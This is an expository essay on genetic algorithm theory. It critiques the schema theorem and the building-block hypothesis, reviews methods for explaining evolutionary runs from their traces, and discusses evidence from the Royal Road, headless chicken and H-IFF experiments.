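Watson states the hypothesis more cautiously in *Analysis of recombinative algorithms on a non-separable building-block problem*, saying that a genetic algorithm performs well when above-average schemata of low order can combine into fitter ones of higher order. This version is much easier to defend, but it leaves open how many real problems meet this condition.

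### Limits of the theorem

*An Overview of Schema Theory* (White, 2014) describes schema theory as seeking a theoretical justification for why genetic algorithms work. Holland's theorem falls well short of providing that justification.

The schema theorem covers only one step from a known population. Applying it to the next step requires new values of f(H) and the population average, f̄, and the obvious way to get them is to run the algorithm. People often read the theorem as a forecast that good short schemata will multiply exponentially, but they can't do so for long. A schema with 25 percent of the population that grew by 20 percent per generation would pass 100 percent in the eighth generation. Growth slows before then because the schema's own spread raises f̄.

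The value of f(H) also changes because it is an average over the instances in the current population. In the two-gene example of epistasis, the average score of the schema 1\* rises as ones spread at the second gene. Whitley concludes that the average score of a random sample from a schema is relevant only for the first generation or two, and that forecasts over several generations would often be useless or misleading.

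In *On Fitness Proportionate Selection and the Schema Theorem*, Riccardo Poli argues that when the quantities in the theorem are random, it should be read as a conditional statement that gives a lower bound on the expected number of instances of a schema, given a particular population and its scores. This narrower reading is correct and useful for modelling, but it does not allow long-range forecasts.

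A more damaging objection is that the theorem also holds for searches that don't work. Its selection part applies to any set of strings, whether or not they share a pattern. In the four-string example, A and D scored 2 and 3 against an average of 3, so together they fill 2 × 2.5/3 = 1.67 parents' places on average. *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (Altenberg, 1995) reviews several such objections, including Nicholas Radcliffe's that the theorem still holds when genotypes are assigned to solutions at random, although there is then no reason to expect a genetic algorithm to do better than random search.

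Altenberg's own example is a needle-in-a-haystack problem, in which one genotype has a high score and all the others have the same low score. Once the population contains the needle, short schemata that match it have above-average scores and spread, as the theorem requires. But crossing the needle with other strings mostly produces low-scoring strings, and new instances of those schemata are no more likely than before to score well.

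Altenberg explains what is missing by deriving the schema theorem from an equation that George Price published in 1970 for biological evolution. Let z be any measurable trait, and z̄ its average. If children on average have the same z as their parents, Price's equation reduces to

z̄′ − z̄ = Cov(z, f/f̄)

where z̄′ is the average in the next generation and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when fitter parents tend to have more of the trait. The full equation has a further term for differences between parents and children.

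If z is 1 for every instance of H and 0 for every other string, its average is the schema's share of the population, P(H), and the covariance is P(H) · (f(H)/f̄ − 1). Selection therefore changes the share to P(H) · f(H)/f̄, which is the first part of Holland's theorem. A bound on the further term gives the losses from crossover. The schema theorem is therefore a special case of Price's equation, with schema membership as the trait.

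We can also let z be 1 for strings that score above some high threshold. The equation then describes whether the search is improving, which depends on whether fitter parents have more children above the threshold. This covariance differs from the one in the schema theorem, and either can be positive without the other. In the needle-in-a-haystack problem, selection favours schemata that match the needle, but the needle's children are mostly no better than those of other strings.

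For crossover, Altenberg derives what he calls the "missing" schema theorem. Each possible cut divides a string into two complementary schemata, one on each side. Improvement depends partly on whether the fittest pairs tend to form high-scoring strings when joined, and partly on how often they already occur together in the population. The theorem turns the building-block hypothesis into a condition that can be checked for a particular problem and population. It also involves far fewer schemata than implicit parallelism suggests. For eight-bit strings under one-point crossover, the formula uses 508 of the 6,305 schemata that leave at least one bit open.

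### Exact schema theorems

Some defenders of schemata think that much of the trouble comes from ignoring what crossover builds. Stephens and Waelbroeck (2000), in *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks*, replace Holland's inequality with an equation that includes it. For a schema with two fixed bits, and leaving out mutation, the equation is

P(H, t+1) = (1 − c) · P′(H) + c · P′(left) · P′(right)

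Here P′ is a share of the population after selection, c = p_c · d(H)/(L − 1) is the chance of a cut between the two fixed bits, and "left" and "right" are the schemata that fix only the left bit and only the right bit. The last term counts instances crossover makes by taking the left bit from one parent and the right bit from another. A schema with more fixed bits needs such a term for every place where a cut could separate those bits.

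The new term greatly changes the results for the 12-bit example. The table gives expected instances out of 100. As before, each schema has 25 instances and scores 20 percent above average, and the mutation rate is the same. The other three combinations of the two bits are assumed to be equally common. The third column covers the case where only strings with both 1s get a higher score, and the fourth covers the case where each 1 adds the same amount separately.

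| Schema | Holland's lower bound | Exact, only the pair helps | Exact, each 1 helps separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\* | 28.0 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| 1\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*1 | 9.0 | 28.9 | 30.2 |

Holland's bound allows the long schema to fall to 9 instances, but it grows in both cases. This is because crossover rebuilds it almost as often as it breaks it, or slightly more often. In the fourth column, selection leaves many strings with only one of the two 1s, and crossover brings the two 1s together in the same string. The long schema benefits most because every cut falls between its fixed bits.

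Stephens and Waelbroeck conclude that short, low-order schemata are not favored in general, and that large ones tend to do better wherever crossover creates more instances of a schema than it destroys. This supports the idea that crossover can assemble parts but contradicts the claim that the parts should be short. Shortness still matters when a schema's fixed bits seldom occur apart. For example, if 10 strings have both ones and the other 90 have neither, the same 20 percent advantage leads to 11.3 instances of the short schema but only 4.6 of the long one.

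The equation is also hierarchical. A four-bit pattern ijkl can come from ijk and l, from ij and kl, or from i and jkl. The longer parts are made of smaller ones in turn, down to single bits, which crossover can't break. Stephens, Waelbroeck and Aguirre, in *Schemata as Building Blocks*, regard this as a general form of the building-block hypothesis and remark that all things have building blocks, "whether they be tables, giraffes or computer programmes". But they concede that the parts need not be fit. Crossover assembles bad strings in the same way as good ones, so the hierarchy alone cannot explain why a run succeeds.

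To make the exact theorem resemble Holland's, Stephens and Waelbroeck introduce effective fitness, f_eff, which includes the effects of crossover and mutation as well as selection:

P(H, t+1) = P(H, t) · f_eff(H, t)/f̄

Stephens and colleagues use two bits at opposite ends of a string to show why ordinary fitness can mislead. The combinations 11 and 00 score 1, while 01 and 10 score 0 and never become parents. If crossover always happens, and 11 and 00 are equally common, half of every new generation still scores zero because crossover keeps recreating 01 and 10. This state is unstable, although Stephens and colleagues call it stable. If 60 percent of the parents are 11 and 40 percent are 00, the split among the next parents is about 69 to 31, and the rarer type soon disappears. The example still shows that a schema can persist for a while without any fitness of its own. However, effective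 fitness is defined as whatever number makes the equation true, so it is circular to explain a schema's growth by its high effective fitness. The explanation has to come from the formula for f_eff, which contains all the terms for breaking and rebuilding the schema.

Poli extended the exact approach from fixed-length bit strings to genetic programming, where candidates are program trees. His *Exact Schema Theorem and Effective Fitness for GP with One-Point Crossover* (2000) gives the expected number of instances of a schema in the next generation. A theory published the following year also covers genetic algorithms with variable-length strings.

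These theorems are much harder to use than Holland's. His bound needs one count, two average scores and a few fixed settings. The exact equation also needs the shares and average scores of a schema's parts, and predicting several generations ahead requires the same values for the parts of those parts. A part's average score depends on the complete strings that contain it. *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007) describes Stephens and Waelbroeck's result as giving exact values after a single generation, a limit it shares with Holland's. Stephens and Waelbroeck expect an exact solution to be impossible in general and hope for approximations like those in physics, which average over unimportant details.

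One can write an exact equation for every string instead of using schemata. In 1994 Whitley considered this practical only up to about 15 bits. Computers are far faster now, but each extra bit doubles the number of strings. There are about 10^15 strings of 50 bits, while a small run of 50 strings over 50 generations evaluates only 2,500.

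## The view that a run can be explained from its records

A computer can easily store every candidate from a run. For 50 strings of 50 bits over 50 generations, the genotypes take up about 16 kilobytes, and the scores and parent links add little more. Even for 1,000 strings of 1,000 bits over 500 generations, the genotypes take up only about 63 megabytes. A person couldn't follow all half a million candidates during the larger run, but could look up any of them in the file afterward.

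Explainable AI is the study of how to make the decisions of computer systems understandable to people. In 2022, Jaume Bacardit, Alexander Brownlee, Stefano Cagnoni, Giovanni Iacca, John McCall and David Walker set out some first directions for combining it with evolutionary computation. All six also worked on the 2024 survey by Zhou and colleagues, which does not require an explanation to be complete. On this view, the hundreds of millions of random draws in a large run don't rule out an explanation, because a useful explanation can omit nearly all of them, although it is difficult to know what to omit.

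The table lists five methods that work from a run's trace.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search trajectory network | The best candidate of each generation, from several runs | A map of places and moves | Where did the runs go, and where did they stop? |
| Principal component analysis | Every genotype, by generation | A few directions of change, with each gene's weight | Which genes changed together, and when? |
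| Population dynamics plot | Scores, parents, and the operator behind each child | A picture of family lines over time | Where did a candidate come from? |
| Surrogate probing | Genotypes and scores | A number for each gene | Which genes matter in this solution? |
| Partial-solution mining | Genotypes and scores | A short list of schemata | What do good candidates have in common? |

### Mapping where the search went

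In *Search Trajectory Networks*, Ochoa, Malan and Blum (2021) turn traces into a graph. For each generation they pick one representative, usually the best candidate, and assign it to a location, which may be a single genotype or a group of similar ones. An arrow leads from each location to the next one the run visits. They then combine the graphs from several runs and count how often the runs follow each arrow.

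Two short runs are enough to build such a network by hand. The strings below come from an example by Ochoa and colleagues, but the scores are fictitious.

| Step | Run 1 | Score | Run 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101010 | 3 | 111000 | 2 |
| 2 | 001011 | 5 | 100011 | 6 |
| 3 | 011010 | 8 | 011010 | 8 |
| 4 | 010010 | 9 | (stopped) | |

If every string is its own location, the network has six locations and five arrows:

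101010 → 001011 → 011010 → 010010

111000 → 100011 → 011010

The final scores, 9 and 8, show only that run 1 did better. The network also shows that run 2 stopped at a string that run 1 reached and then left. The better string, 010010, is one flip away, so run 2 was not stuck and might have needed only a little more time. Ochoa and colleagues also summarise such networks in a few numbers. One is best-strength, the number of arrivals at the best location divided by the number of runs, which is 1/2 here.

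Long genotypes seldom match exactly, so real runs may never meet on such a map. Ochoa and colleagues therefore group strings that agree at the positions that vary most. They measure variation by entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where p is the share of the distinct strings that have a given value at that position. In the example, the first two positions are each 1 in half of the six strings, which gives the highest possible entropy, 1. The fourth position is always 0 and has an entropy of 0. Keeping only the first two positions shortens the runs to 10 → 00 → 01 → 01 and 11 → 10 → 01.

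Both runs now end in the best location, and best-strength rises to 1 (leaving out the arrow from 01 to itself). On the coarser map, finding the best string looks the same as just missing it. This also happened in one of the experiments by Ochoa and colleagues. On a test function called Salomon, 90 percent of one algorithm's runs reached the location that contained the best solution, but none found the solution itself.

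Ochoa and colleagues' study of a facility-location problem shows what such a map can add. In one version, 40 of 200 places had to be chosen for facilities to minimize the total distance from every place to its nearest facility. They ran a genetic algorithm, an ant-colony algorithm and an iterated local search ten times each, for 100 seconds per run. The local search, which repeatedly disturbs a solution and then improves it, found an optimal solution every time, while the other two never did.

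Without grouping, the map had 816 locations, and no two algorithms shared any of them. The ten local searches had ended at ten different optimal solutions. Grouping by the 11 most variable positions reduced the map to 243 locations, 11 of them shared. Nine of the ten solutions now fell in one location, and many of the genetic algorithm's paths looped back on themselves. Ochoa and colleagues concluded that the genetic algorithm took small steps and soon got trapped, rather close to where it had started. This diagnosis is useful because an engineer could respond by trying larger mutations. But they chose this grouping because the maps with finer groupings were still unreadable, and someone without their experience might have chosen a different one.

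A variant by Thomson, Renau and colleagues, described in *Stalling in Space* (2025), maps where a search stalls. They report that it gives insights into algorithms' behaviour that other models cannot, and recommend it even for algorithms without local search.

### Finding genes that change together

The best candidate of each generation may be unlike the rest of the population. Fyvie (2024), in *Explainability of Non-Deterministic Solvers*, therefore analyses whole populations, using a standard statistical technique called principal component analysis. It treats each genotype as a point in a space with one axis per gene and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to this one, and so on. A candidate x has the coordinate

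t = v · (x − x̄)

along a direction v, where x̄ is the average of all the candidates. Plotting the average coordinates of each generation draws the population's path. The entries of v, called loadings, give each gene's weight in that direction.

Suppose a trace covers two genes, and half of the candidates are 00 and half are 11. All the spread lies along the diagonal, so v is (0.71, 0.71) and both genes have the same loading. The analysis correctly shows that the genes changed together, but not why. They may depend on each other, as in the earlier example of epistasis, or only one may be useful, with the other hitchhiking.

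The projection can also hide differences. If the trace contains a few 01s and 10s as well, both have the coordinate 0, so they appear at the same point in a plot of this one direction. A researcher can measure how much of the variance the plot leaves out. One direction captures all of it when the trace contains only 00 and 11, but half when all four combinations are equally common. The researcher can also check anything that looks odd in the plot against the full trace.

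Fyvie finds that the projection preserves enough structure to identify simple interactions between genes. The method also tracks a population's diversity about as well as an established measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence. Fyvie extends the method from bit strings to real numbers and categories, and applies it to a staff roster. The results are much harder to check for a roster than for a benchmark, because nobody has written down beforehand which of the roster's variables interact.

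### Following family lines

Walter, Walker and Craven introduced population dynamics plots in *An Explainable Visualisation of the Evolutionary Search Process* (2022). Walter explains how they work in *Understanding Optimisation Processes with Biologically-Inspired Visualisations* (2023). The program numbers every candidate and records its generation, its parents and the operator that produced it. It then plots each candidate in three dimensions, with generation on the vertical axis and two scores on the others. Green diamonds show candidates produced by mutation, black crosses show those produced by crossover, and dotted lines connect candidates to their parents.

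Walter applied the plots to the layout of an offshore wind farm with 100 possible turbine sites, where the two scores were power output and cost. Mutation had a probability of 0.9 and crossover 0.1. In a run of 100 candidates over 20 generations, the children of crossover did not survive into the next generation. Walter concluded that crossover was narrowing the search too early. The plot is good evidence that those children disappeared, but not for Walter's explanation, because there were few of them and this was a single run. In another run, with 10 candidates over 150 generations, some children of crossover survived late in the search. That plot also helped Walter see that the search had settled on a single area by about generation 120, which is useful to know when computing time costs money.

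Comparing settings gives better evidence about causes. Walter ran the algorithm on a small packing problem with seven items, using mutation alone, crossover alone and an equal mixture. The candidates stayed far apart under mutation alone and bunched together quickly under crossover alone. Walter ran each setting only once, with 10 candidates, so the comparison shows how the plots can help but does not establish a general rule.

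Problems with more than two scores need a projection here too. Walter uses multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve the distances between points. In one test problem with three scores, the best trade-offs form separate patches. Someone who did not already know about the patches could easily have missed them in the plot of the scores, but the plot of the genotypes showed four separate pillars.

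Large family trees are too crowded to read, but researchers can compute statistics from them. Several studies have done so for MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that sorts candidates by traits such as a robot's size and keeps the best one of each kind. A mediocre candidate of one kind may have an excellent descendant of another, and researchers call such ancestors stepping stones. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) found that the direct parents of the best candidates pointed to fairly local searches that overlapped. Longer lineages suggested that a search confined to one kind of candidate might have missed some of the best ones.

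*MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) compared ancestors across many runs of three algorithms that evolved robots. The ancestors of MAP-Elites solutions had more varied bodies than those from the other two algorithms, even though one of the others had many orders of magnitude more ancestors. A linear model could predict a run's best score from the variety and quality of its ancestors. This is stronger evidence than a single picture, but it is still a correlation. Good robots tend to have good parents under any algorithm that selects for quality, so part of the prediction is expected.

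Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, study such ancestors with search trajectory networks. Their experiment compares MAP-Elites with a genetic algorithm on a task in which an agent must find its way through a maze. The agent's controller is a polynomial, a neural network or a program tree that turns the agent's position into its next step. Each location in the network is a place where agents end up, and the arrows lead from ancestors to their offspring. *Search Trajectories Illuminated* (Ochoa, 2024) described the experiment while it was under way.

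This is an important change from the usual network, in which an arrow connects the best candidates of successive generations even if they are unrelated. In the example of two short runs, nothing shows that 001011 descended from 101010. Anyone who takes such an arrow to mean that one solution turned into another may be assuming a descent that never happened.

### Measuring which genes matter

Ancestry doesn't show which parts of the final solution are important. Singh and colleagues address this with a surrogate, a model that predicts a candidate's score with little computation. They fit it to the genotypes and scores from a run. Then they flip each bit of the best solution found, one at a time, restoring it before flipping the next. They treat a bit as important if flipping it changes the predicted score a lot.

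The method was tested on four benchmark problems, using 100 strings of 100 bits over 100 generations. One problem gives a higher score when neighbouring bits differ, so a good solution alternates between ones and zeros. A surrogate fitted to the first generation alone gave a noisy picture of this pattern, while one fitted to all the generations showed it more clearly. In Trap5, the best blocks are all ones, but selection at first favours zeros. The run settled on zeros, and the surrogate reflected this.

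Replacing the surrogate with the real fitness function would give a similar answer. Flipping any one bit lowers the score of a 00000 block from 4 to 3 and that of a 11111 block from 5 to 0, so every bit looks right in both. Testing one bit at a time correctly describes the neighbourhood of a solution but cannot reveal that a better block lies five flips away. Testing groups of five bits could reveal it, but 100 bits form about 75 million such groups.

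A surrogate can also be wrong about the neighbourhood. Testing the 100 single flips with the real fitness function would reveal any errors and take 100 evaluations, compared with about 10,000 candidates in the run itself. If each evaluation takes an hour, a user could check only the few bits that the surrogate ranks highest. Singh and colleagues want to know what information the search has gathered about the problem, so they don't regard the surrogate's bias towards the run's own candidates as a defect. The zeros on Trap5 are the right answer for that purpose, but a user who takes them as advice about the problem will be misled.

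### Finding patterns that good candidates share

In *Mining Potentially Explanatory Patterns via Partial Solutions*, Catalano, Brownlee and colleagues (2024) look instead for combinations of genes, called partial solutions, which have the same form as schemata. In a staffing problem, for example, a partial solution might show that giving certain employees certain tasks is beneficial.

The method starts from a collection of candidates with known scores and searches for patterns that do well on three measures. Simplicity is the number of positions a pattern leaves open, and mean fitness is the average score of the candidates that fit it. The third measure, atomicity, favours patterns whose fixed values depend on one another. It is needed because joining two unrelated good patterns usually produces another high-scoring pattern from which the user learns nothing new.

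To calculate atomicity, Catalano and colleagues rescale the scores so that the worst candidate counts as 0 and all the scores add up to 1. For each fixed value in a pattern, they compute

contribution = p_AB · ln(p_AB / (p_A · p_B))

Here p_AB is the total rescaled score of the candidates that fit the whole pattern, p_A is the total for those that have this one value, and p_B is the total for those that fit the rest of the pattern. The pattern's atomicity is its lowest contribution.

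In the two-gene example of epistasis, the scores of 00, 01, 10 and 11 were 2, 1, 1 and 3, which rescale to 1/3, 0, 0 and 2/3. The totals for 11, 1\* and \*1 are all 2/3, so the contribution of 11 is 2/3 · ln 1.5, or about 0.27. If the genes instead act separately, with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the rescaled scores are 0, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the contribution is 1/2 · ln(8/9), or about −0.06. The measure therefore favours keeping 11 together when the genes interact and splitting it into 1\* and \*1 when they don't.

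Catalano and colleagues tested the method on problems whose important patterns they already knew. One was a Trap problem with 25 bits in five blocks, where the method had to return all five blocks of ones in a list of at most 50 patterns. Starting from 10,000 random strings, it succeeded in 93 percent of 100 attempts. When a genetic algorithm first evolved the strings for between 10 and 200 generations, the success rate fell to between 49 and 60 percent. They suggest that this may be because hitchhiking values look like part of the pattern.

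This result counts against the idea of learning about a problem from a run, because random strings were more informative than evolved ones. It does not refute the idea, since the mining used only the final population, and a full trace would also contain the random strings from the start. Singh and colleagues got clearer results from all the generations than from the first one, but their first generation had only 100 strings.

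The patterns captured real information about the problem. When Catalano and colleagues assembled new candidates from them, they consistently found the best solution to the Trap problem with a large enough budget, while the ordinary genetic algorithm almost never did. However, scoring a pattern took 50 to 100 times as long as scoring a candidate. Larger patterns would also need far more data, because a pattern with five fixed bits has about 310 instances among 10,000 random strings, while one with ten has about 10.

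### From how to why

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that methods for studying a search's path focus more on how the search proceeds than on why it chooses particular solutions. A map may show that eight of ten runs ended in the same place, but the cause could be the problem, the operators, the settings or the way the map groups the candidates.

The trace can also show why a small event happened. In the four-string example, it would show exactly which cut and which mutation eliminated 11101110, leaving only the random numbers unexplained. Explaining why a whole run settled on one kind of solution is much harder, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which the trace does not record.

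Supporters of this view can reply that researchers still have the program and can change one thing and run it again. Zhou and colleagues describe software that varies an algorithm's components and settings and estimates how much each contributes to its performance. They also describe tests for structural bias, which can use random scores to show whether an algorithm searches certain regions more than others, whatever the problem. These experiments provide better evidence about causes than any picture. But they explain what an algorithm tends to do, and the run that produced the schedule a user asks about may have been untypical.

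### Whether the explanations help people

Engineers seem to want explanations. Walter cites a 2021 survey of engineers by Vincalek and colleagues in which 65 percent knew of evolutionary algorithms and 76 percent expressed a lack of trust in the algorithms' solutions and how they are generated. But researchers have hardly tested whether explanations help the people who want them. Singh and colleagues and Catalano and colleagues evaluated their methods on benchmark problems, without users. In their case studies, Ochoa and colleagues interpreted their maps themselves.

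Walter calls the population dynamics plot highly effective at explaining a search, but was the only person to judge it and left a usability study to future work. This is a weak test because Walter already knew the settings. It isn't surprising that somebody who has set mutation to 90 percent can see from the plot that mutation dominates. The EvoMaestro user study concerns a different kind of search, in which a language model writes the changes.

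A better test would show the plots to engineers who don't know the settings and ask them questions with right and wrong answers, such as whether a longer run would have found something better. Asking whether they trust the result more would not be enough, because a clear, attractive picture of the search could make people trust a bad schedule that exploits a loophole in the scoring rule.

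## Does crossover combine useful parts?

The Royal Road functions, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 1992, directly test the building-block hypothesis. Their best solution consists of short, fit pieces, so crossover should lead a genetic algorithm straight to it.

### The Royal Road experiments

The function R1 scores strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earns 8 points if all its bits are ones and 0 otherwise, so a string of all ones gets the top score of 64. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest describe two expectations in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* A genetic algorithm should solve R1 quickly, because crossover can combine complete blocks from different strings. Hill climbing, which changes a single string one bit at a time, should do badly, because after one block is complete, the score doesn't rise again until all eight bits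 of another block are ones.

Both expectations were wrong. Across 200 runs, the genetic algorithm needed 61,334 evaluations on average, while random-mutation hill climbing needed 6,179. This method flips one random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls.

Two other hill climbers did fail as expected, never solving R1 within 256,000 evaluations. In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest attribute the difference to how the climbers treat ties, which are mutations that leave the score unchanged. The two that failed accept only improvements. If a block has five ones, no single flip improves its score, so they make no progress on it and eventually start again from a new random string. Random-mutation hill climbing accepts ties, so the bits of an incomplete block keep changing until all eight are ones. Neutral mutations were essential in Wolfram's experiments for much the same reason.

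The first Royal Road experiment had looked much better for crossover. Its version of the function gave extra points for adjacent complete blocks. The genetic algorithm solved it in 590 generations on average with crossover and 1,022 without, and the hill climber in that experiment never solved it. Crossover helped the genetic algorithm, but that doesn't mean a genetic algorithm with crossover is better than a simpler method. That comparison depends heavily on which simpler method the researchers choose.

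### Hitchhiking

Mitchell and colleagues blamed much of the slowness on hitchhiking, which a smaller problem can illustrate. Suppose strings have six bits in two blocks of three, and each string scores 1 point plus 3 for each block that is all ones. A population of eight contains 111001, which scores 4, and seven strings without a complete block, which score 1 each. If fitness-proportionate selection acts alone and every generation exactly matches the expected proportions, the number of copies of 111001 rises from 1 to 2.9, then 5.6, then 7.2.

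The zeros in the fourth and fifth places spread along with the good block, although they contribute nothing. If four of the other seven strings had a 1 in the fourth place at the start, on average fewer than one string still has it after three generations. Crossover can then do little to build the second block, because both parents usually have these zeros.

The zeros closest to the good block are the hardest to remove. A six-bit string can be cut in five places. If the good block is the first three bits, only the cut right after the third bit lets a child keep the block and take its fourth bit from the other parent. Three of the five cuts let it keep the block and take its sixth bit from the other parent.

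Hitchhiking also explains an unexpected result of the 1992 experiment. Mitchell and colleagues removed the extra points for groups of two and four blocks, expecting the search to slow down, but the average time fell from 590 generations to 427. With the extra points, a string with two adjacent blocks could score 32, while a string with one block scored 8. The higher-scoring string's descendants took over the population within a few generations, and other blocks became rare or disappeared.

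They discovered this by plotting how the share of the population that had each block changed over time. This supports the view that people can explain a run from its records, even when they predicted it wrongly. But the researchers had designed the function themselves and knew exactly which patterns to plot.

### How fast a genetic algorithm could be

Mitchell, Holland and Forrest also calculated how long random-mutation hill climbing should take on a function with N blocks of K bits. With a single block, every incomplete pattern scores the same, so the hill climber moves at random among the 2^K patterns until it reaches all ones. The average number of evaluations this takes, E, is slightly more than 2^K because the hill climber often returns to patterns it has already tried. For K = 8, E is 301.2, while 2^K is 256.

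With N blocks, each block receives only one flip in N, but the hill climber is searching all N blocks at once. The first complete block therefore still takes about E evaluations. After that, any flip inside the complete block lowers the score and is wasted. Only (N − 1)/N of the flips can help, so the second block takes E · N/(N − 1) evaluations, the third takes E · N/(N − 2), and the last takes E · N. Adding these up gives

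E · N · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For eight blocks of eight bits, this is 301.2 × 8 × 2.72, or about 6,549, close to the measured 6,179.

They compared this with an idealised genetic algorithm that has a list of the desired blocks in advance. It draws a completely new random string at every step. Whenever the string contains a block that is still missing, the algorithm immediately crosses it into a saved string. A random string contains a given block with probability p = 1/2^K, so the chance that all N blocks have appeared after t strings is

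[1 − (1 − p)^t]^N

The average time until the last block appears is then approximately

2^K · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

For R1 this is about 696 evaluations, roughly a ninth of the hill climber's time. Most of this advantage is a factor of N (8 for R1), because each new random string tests all N blocks, while a single bit flip tests only one. The remaining factor, 301.2/256, arises because the hill climber revisits patterns it has already tried.

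Nobody could use the idealised algorithm in practice, since anyone with a list of the blocks could simply write down the answer. Its purpose is to show what a real genetic algorithm would have to do to come close:

- The population must supply nearly independent samples of every block. This takes a large population, slow selection and enough mutation that no position has the same value in almost every string.
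- Selection must be strong enough to keep the blocks already found, but weak enough to prevent hitchhiking.
- Crossover must combine two blocks much faster than the search finds new ones.
- The problem must have enough blocks for a factor of N to matter.

These conditions partly conflict, because frequent mutation keeps the samples varied but also breaks complete blocks. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tried to balance them in R4, a 128-bit function that raises the score only slightly at each new level. On R4, the genetic algorithm reached the second and third levels much faster than random-mutation hill climbing did, and it reached the third about twice as often. Neither method reached the fourth and last level within a million evaluations.

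Howard and Sheppard, in *The Royal Road Not Taken*, tried to measure how much hitchhiking hinders a genetic algorithm on R1. Their model records only which blocks each string has completed and treats the bits of incomplete blocks as new coin tosses in every generation, so zeros in those blocks can't hitchhike. A second calculation also removes the losses due to chance in choosing parents.

| Search on R1 | Average evaluations |
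|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, 128 strings | 64,490 |
| Genetic algorithm, about 500 strings | 33,041 |
| Model without hitchhiking, 128 strings | 18,432 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Model without hitchhiking or chance losses, 128 strings | 3,896 |
| Idealised genetic algorithm | 696 |

The model without hitchhiking may exaggerate the damage hitchhiking does, since new coin tosses also make the search inside each block more efficient. Even so, it took about three times as long as the hill climber, so hitchhiking isn't the whole explanation. Howard and Sheppard conclude that the main problem is the number of evaluations a population requires. With about 8,000 strings, the real algorithm needed about as few generations as their calculation without chance losses, but it used far more evaluations in total. Someone who can score thousands of candidates at once might still prefer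 the large population.

Another response was to make the problem harder for hill climbers. Belding (2001), in *Potholes on the Royal Road*, added small penalties around the good blocks, so a search that changes one bit at a time has to accept a loss of 0.1 points before it can join two blocks. This stopped random-mutation hill climbing completely, while the genetic algorithm succeeded in 48 of 50 runs, with an average of 65,063 evaluations. Belding then changed the hill climber to accept losses of up to 0.1 points, and it succeeded in all 50 runs with an average of 6,244. Building in the depth of the potholes gives the new hill climber an unfair advantage, but that is very little knowledge for a tenfold reduction in evaluations.

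### The headless chicken test

Crossover passes information from one candidate to another, and it also changes many genes in a single step. Jones's *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search* proposes testing whether passing information helps by rerunning the genetic algorithm with a random string in place of one parent in each crossover. Jones named this the "headless chicken" test in a 1995 doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search*.

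Suppose a 64-bit parent crosses with a random string and the cut falls after the 40th bit. The child keeps the parent's first 40 bits and gets 24 random ones, about 12 of which differ from the parent's. This is a large mutation, or macromutation. The random string has never undergone selection, so any useful bits it contributes are there by chance. If the algorithm works just as well with random partners, its success with ordinary crossover is no evidence that crossover combines good parts. Jones argues that in such cases macromutation without a population could do as well or better.

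The results depend on the problem. Watson reports that Jones's macromutation hill climber is much faster than a genetic algorithm at solving Royal Road functions and trap problems in which each block's bits are adjacent. The hill climber picks two points on a single string and randomises everything between them. This suits problems whose blocks are made of adjacent bits, because it can rewrite one block without changing the others.

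*Subtree Crossover* compared ordinary crossover of program trees with two versions that use random material, and both versions did at least as well as ordinary crossover. The paper concludes that swapping branches between programs works mainly as a macromutation, limited by the branches present in the population.

*Reverse Hillclimbing, Genetic Algorithms and the Busy Beaver Problem* (Jones and Rawlins, 1993) studied a different kind of search over programs, in which the task is to find the very small program that writes the most ones before it stops. A genetic algorithm found an optimal solution after examining a tiny part of the search space, but it used more evaluations than even the simplest form of hill climbing. This shows only that the whole algorithm did badly, because the comparison didn't isolate crossover as a headless chicken test would.

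The headless chicken test gives clearer evidence when crossover fails than when it succeeds. Suppose the population has become fairly uniform and two parents differ in 10 percent of their bits. Uniform crossover between them changes about 5 percent of a parent's bits, while crossing that parent with a random string, as the test does, changes about 25 percent. Ordinary crossover might do better only because smaller changes are less destructive at this stage. A fairer comparison would use random changes of the same size.

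### Parts that depend on one another

Watson thinks Royal Road functions are a poor test because their blocks are independent. Each block has one best setting, whatever the other blocks contain, so a search can solve them one at a time and doesn't need a population to keep alternatives.

Watson's own problem, called H-IFF, gives each block two equally good settings, all zeros or all ones. The blocks are the whole string, its halves, their halves, and so on down to single bits. A block earns points equal to its length if all its bits are the same, so single bits always score. For example, 00001011 earns 8 points for its single bits, 6 for three matching pairs, 4 for 0000 and nothing for the whole string, a total of 18. The two best strings, 00000000 and 11111111, each score 32.

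The string 11110000 scores 24, and both of its halves are perfect, but they don't match. Mutation would have to flip four particular bits at once without changing the other four. For N bits, this step takes an expected time of about 2^N, even at the best mutation rate. Jones's macromutation hill climber does better but still needs exponential time. But crossing 11110000 with 00001111 in the middle produces both best strings immediately.

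Watson proves that a very simple search can use this structure. It keeps two strings with opposite bits, crosses them at a random point, and keeps the children if the better child beats the better parent. Any imperfect string contains a block with two uniform halves that don't match, such as 00 and 11 in 0011. Crossing the strings between those halves makes them match, which earns extra points. It loses none, because the opposite string scores exactly as much on each side of the cut. A perfect string has N − 1 blocks of two or more bits, so the search needs at most N − 1 improvements. Each takes at most N − 1 tries on average, because there are N − 1 places to cut. The search therefore needs fewer than N² steps on average, which is 4,096 for 64 bits.

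This proof is weaker evidence for crossover than it seems, because the two strings are opposites, and swapping their tails has the same effect as flipping every bit after the cut in a single string. Watson acknowledges this objection, which Hoehn and Reeves had raised about crossover between opposite strings in general. But Watson also tested a variant in which the good settings of a block are not opposites. The two-string search fails on this variant, while a genetic algorithm with a larger population solves it in a time consistent with an estimate that assumes it assembles blocks.

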